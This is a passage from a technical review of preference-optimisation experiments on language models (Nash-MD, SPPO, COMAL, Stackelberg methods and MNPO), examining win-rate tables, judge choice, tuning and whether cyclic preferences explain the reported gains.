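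Voting rules other than maximal lotteries have the same weakness. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how close two candidates are by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other, or by the average number of other candidates ranked between them. He studies three rules that ignore exact copies: instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices in each round, and Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, which use majority margins. With four or more candidates, near copies can affect the result under all three rules, however small the positive distance between them.

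Delemazure's data are more reassuring. In Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure-skating competitions, the more similar two candidates were, the less often removing one changed the result. Such changes were especially rare under rules that ignore exact copies. Delemazure didn't test maximal lotteries. Paraphrases from a language model should be much more alike than election candidates, which helps, but there are also far more of them, and each could tip a narrow majority. A developer can check for this effect by adding paraphrases of the leading answers to a prompt, solving the small game again and comparing each answer's total probability, including its paraphrases, before and after.

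## What experiments with language models have shown

Several experiments support the claim that NLHF produces better models than training on a reward, at least according to the judges the researchers chose. There is much less support for the claim that it does so because it handles cyclic preferences, partly because two of the recent experiments trained on preferences that contain no cycles.

### The original summarisation experiment

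Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Every model started from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference policy. PaLM 2 Large then compared fourteen models, including one trained by ordinary RLHF, in pairs. The Nash-MD models differed only in how much weight the reference policy had in the opponent, from zero (plain self-play) to one (the reference policy alone).

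| Weight of the reference policy | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Plain self-play was about level with RLHF, and Nash-MD with a small weight did better. But as the weight increases, the win rate falls from 59.8 to 51.9 per cent and then rises to 56.1, which suggests that chance differences between runs can change it by several points. The best result therefore probably overstates the advantage, and the average for the three smallest positive weights is 55.9 per cent.

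The model in the last row trained only to beat the starting model, so it should have the highest win rate against it, apart from the effects of the KL penalty and errors in the preference model. Instead, it has the lowest of all the trained models. A likely reason is that the policy learns little from an opponent that almost always loses. If so, the choice of opponent affects how well training works, whatever target the developer has in mind.

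Cycles between models don't explain the result either. Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125 beat all thirteen other models, so it was the Condorcet winner. The only cycles were among four closely matched models, including RLHF and self-play, and no majority among those four exceeded 51.2 per cent. But these results are averages over many posts and could hide cycles on individual posts.

Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't show that either approach is superior. RLHF used a reward model and the other methods used a preference model, so a difference in quality between the two models could explain the result. They also used the same training parameters for all the NLHF methods instead of tuning each one, and say that a proper comparison would need a larger evaluation.

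### SPPO and the question of who teaches

In their 2024 paper on SPPO, Wu and colleagues moved from summaries to general instructions. They trained on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and compared answers with PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. They tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. A length-controlled version of the score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

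SPPO raised this score by more than 11 points, to 28.53 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 38.77 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues report that it also outperformed repeated rounds of DPO and IPO on several other benchmarks, where models trained with those methods tended to get worse as they were optimised for PairRM's preferences. The scores were strong for small models in 2024, but GPT-4-Turbo is no longer a demanding baseline.

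No larger model wrote or judged the training answers in this experiment, which is one of its strengths. Wu and colleagues contrast this setup with Direct Nash Optimization, a method from the same year which added GPT-4's answers to the training data and used GPT-4 to score the rest. A model trained that way may improve by copying GPT-4, which would happen even if the training were not set up as a game.

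AlpacaEval can't test the equilibrium's guarantee, because it uses one fixed opponent.

### COMAL under two judges

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they took the training preferences from a simulated population of two equally weighted reward models. They evaluated the finished models with the same simulated population on AlpacaEval instructions, and with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

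| Comparison | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| COMAL's win rate against INPO, training judge | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| COMAL's win rate against iterative IPO, training judge | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| AlpacaEval with GPT-4: COMAL, iterative IPO | 53.5, 50.6 | 42.2, 42.9 |
| Arena-Hard with GPT-4: COMAL, iterative IPO | 41.3, 43.8 | 63.0, 64.5 |

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, which puts the standard error of a win rate under 2 points, so COMAL clearly wins under the judge it was trained on. Under GPT-4, it trails iterative IPO in three of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard uses a fixed opponent, which isn't what COMAL optimises for, and that they tested iterative IPO at its best point but COMAL at the end of training. Both points are fair, but the evidence for COMAL's advantage still comes from the judge used to train it.

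The Llama comparison also gave COMAL more training. With a weak penalty, iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated after six rounds, so Liu and colleagues compared their six-round versions with COMAL after 18 rounds, the last 12 of which used a much stronger penalty. The other methods also ran for 18 rounds with a strong penalty throughout, and did worse, but they were never run with a weak penalty followed by a strong one, as COMAL was. COMAL's lead was smaller in the Qwen comparison, which is fairer because all three methods used the same penalty setting. They differed mainly in how often they updated the reference policy: every round for iterative IPO, every six rounds for COMAL, and never for INPO.

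The same experiment shows how much fresh answers matter. Ordinary IPO trained once on answers from the starting model, while iterative IPO covered roughly the same number of instructions in six rounds, with new answers from the latest policy each time. On Llama, iterative IPO beat ordinary IPO in 79.3 per cent of comparisons. COMAL trained for longer and beat ordinary IPO in 78.4 per cent, so iterative IPO alone achieves nearly all of COMAL's lead over one-round training.

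A defender of NLHF can answer that iterative IPO is itself a form of self-play, so some of its success comes from the game. To settle this, we would have to compare iterative IPO with repeated training on a reward, using answers generated just as recently.

### A simulated population without cycles

COMAL's advantage in these two tests can't come from handling cycles among answers, because the simulated population never has any. For two answers *y* and *z*, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the leads that the two reward models give *y*. The preference probability is

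$$P(y \succ z) \;=\; \tfrac12\,\sigma(d_1) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(d_2).$$

This is above one half when $\sigma(d_1) > 1 - \sigma(d_2)$. Since $1 - \sigma(d_2) = \sigma(-d_2)$, the condition is $d_1 + d_2 > 0$. So the majority always prefers the answer with the higher total score from the two reward models. Preferences based on total scores can't form a cycle, so the von Neumann winner gives the answer with the highest total.

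As Liu and colleagues say, a single Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce these probabilities exactly. But a developer who trained on the sum of the two scores, without a penalty, would aim at the same policy as COMAL. COMAL's lead over the other methods must therefore come from how well it optimises, for example through the stability it gains by moving the reference policy only occasionally. Better optimisation is useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence that rewards are inadequate.

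In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds with a judge that compares two answers directly, so its preferences could form cycles. COMAL's best version beat INPO's best version by 51.3 to 48.7, a difference well within the range of chance. COMAL's final version beat INPO's final version by 56.8 to 43.2, because INPO had got worse in the later rounds. This again suggests that COMAL is more stable, although the experiment didn't measure whether the judge's preferences formed cycles.

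### Against online training on a reward

Pásztor and colleagues made the comparison that COMAL's experiments lack. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Nash-MD, with their own Stackelberg method, and with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises a reward on answers from the current policy. Each method used the same starting model, prompts and number of training steps. The prompts came from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers compared the resulting models using a preference model trained on those ratings.

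| Policy | Against the starting model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Stackelberg leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Stackelberg follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

This is the best direct evidence here that training in a game can beat online training on a reward. RLOO also trained on freshly generated answers, so they can't explain the difference. But the learned preference model that supplied the game's payoff also judged the results, which gave Nash-MD and the Stackelberg method an advantage similar to COMAL's.

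Tuning may also have favoured the game-based methods. Pásztor and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for RLOO, 27 for the Stackelberg method and 45 for Nash-MD, then kept the one for each method with the highest win rate over the starting model. The best of 45 combinations will tend to look better than the best of nine even if the methods are equally good. The chosen weight of the reference policy in Nash-MD was 0.75, which lost heavily to RLHF in the summarisation experiment, so a good setting for one task may not work on another.

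Both the follower's training and its second attempt at an answer matter, since Nash-MD won only 49.3 per cent of comparisons when asked to improve its own answers. A fairer comparison might be with a Nash-MD policy that writes two independent answers and uses the preference model to choose between them. If the preference model ranks all answers in a strict, fixed order, the better of two draws beats a third draw two times in three. The follower has the practical advantage of not needing the preference model after training.

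Pásztor and colleagues chose a dataset with several attributes so that preferences would be diverse, and they acknowledge that their preference model is somewhat intransitive. But an overall win rate doesn't show whether Nash-MD beats RLOO because it handles cycles better. If that were the reason, its lead should be larger on prompts whose answers form cycles than on other prompts.

### Longer answers

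In a larger experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Tulu 3, an openly released family of models. They compared it with the family's own DPO model, which was trained from the same starting model on the same prompts. IFEval, in the last column, tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
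|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8 | 14.3 | 67.5 |
| DPO | 33.4 | 40.2 | 75.2 |
| Stackelberg leader | 35.0 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| Stackelberg follower | 44.6 | 34.5 | 61.9 |

Both Stackelberg policies beat DPO when the scores are corrected for length, but DPO beats both without the correction. The correction estimates what the judge would prefer if length didn't matter, so an 11-point lead that depends on it is weaker evidence than a lead that holds with or without it. The follower also follows verifiable instructions less reliably than the starting model.

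Another difference is that the DPO model learned from answers and judgements by frontier models, while the Stackelberg model learned from its own answers, compared by a 70-billion-parameter judge. Any of these differences could affect the scores, so the table is more a comparison of two complete training recipes than of game-based and reward-based training.

Length was also a problem for iterative IPO in Liu and colleagues' smallest experiment, where the method's answers grew rapidly longer as its win rate fell behind. Developers who test a self-play method should therefore report answer lengths at every round, as Liu and colleagues did in that experiment.

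### More players, one reward model

A different team, also Wu and colleagues, tested Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) on Gemma-2-9B-it, using three rounds of training and GPT-5-mini as the final judge. Their September 2025 preprint gives these scores:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
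| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

MNPO comes first on all three benchmarks, although its lead over INPO is only about one point on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the method's ability to handle diverse and non-transitive preferences, but all the training preferences came from one reward model that gives each answer a single score, so they were neither diverse nor cyclic. The gains more likely arise because, as with COMAL, training against a mixture of past policies makes the updates more stable.

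There is also reason to doubt the Arena-Hard scores. GPT-5 scored 41.42 on the same test with the same judge, below the 9-billion-parameter starting model. This suggests that this version of the test is a poor measure of quality, although Wu and colleagues simply call it surprising that MNPO outperforms GPT-5. Scores on AlpacaEval also depend heavily on the judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.24 here and 24.66 in Pásztor and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 was the judge, so comparing AlpacaEval scores from different papers is a poor way to rank methods.

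Wu and colleagues also checked whether the training damaged other abilities. The average over seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense rose from 70.28 to 71.08, and the average over four mathematics and coding tests rose from 46.61 to 48.10. They highlight that only MNPO scored above zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 3.33 per cent, or one problem out of 30.

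### Experiments with a known cycle

If researchers build the preferences themselves, they can compute the equilibrium and see how close each method gets to it. Liu and colleagues did this with the three-response cycle described earlier, where the von Neumann winner assigns probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11 to the responses.

| Policy | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy (20%, 50%, 30%) | 64% |
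| Always the response with the highest Borda score | 80% |
| Regularised equilibrium, INPO's target (β = 0.1) | about 53% |
| COMAL after 5,000 steps | 50% |

In this test, using the game instead of a fitted reward makes a large difference. A developer who maximised a reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs would get a policy that loses to one rival by 80 to 20. But the policies are lists of three probabilities rather than language models, and the majorities of 80 and 90 per cent are far larger than a three-way cycle can produce when each person ranks the options consistently.

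The colour experiment with Gemma 2 2B did use cyclic preferences with a language model. But it had the weaknesses described earlier, and it allowed only three answers, so the model didn't have to discover good ones.

A small change to Liu and colleagues' larger set-up would fill this gap. Two reward models with unequal weights, or three with equal weights, can produce cycles. Researchers could then train one policy with COMAL and another by online reinforcement learning on a fitted reward, using the same prompts and the same number of judgements. If COMAL led only when the population's preferences had cycles, its lead would come from the game formulation, whereas if the lead were the same with and without cycles, it would come from better optimisation.

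That experiment should also measure exploitability, which the published tournaments measure only partly. For example, one Nash-MD model beat the RLHF summariser 59.8 per cent of the time with PaLM 2 as judge, so the summariser's exploitability under that judge is at least 0.098. COMAL beat every other entrant but may still be exploitable, because nobody had trained those entrants to beat it.

### Use in released models

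These experiments used small research models, and the newer ones had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about what the developers of leading systems do. In their paper on MNPO, Wu and colleagues name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely deployed systems that reward-based training made possible, but the reports they cite for these systems are from 2022 and 2023. The Tulu 3 model in Pásztor and colleagues' comparison was trained with DPO.

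Liu and colleagues see a resemblance between COMAL and the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. Its developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, much as COMAL does between rounds. This shows that a moving reference policy is practical at large scale. But DeepSeek-R1 isn't an example of NLHF, because it learned from rewards. To turn its procedure into COMAL, a developer would have to replace each answer's reward with its win rate against the current policy's other answers.
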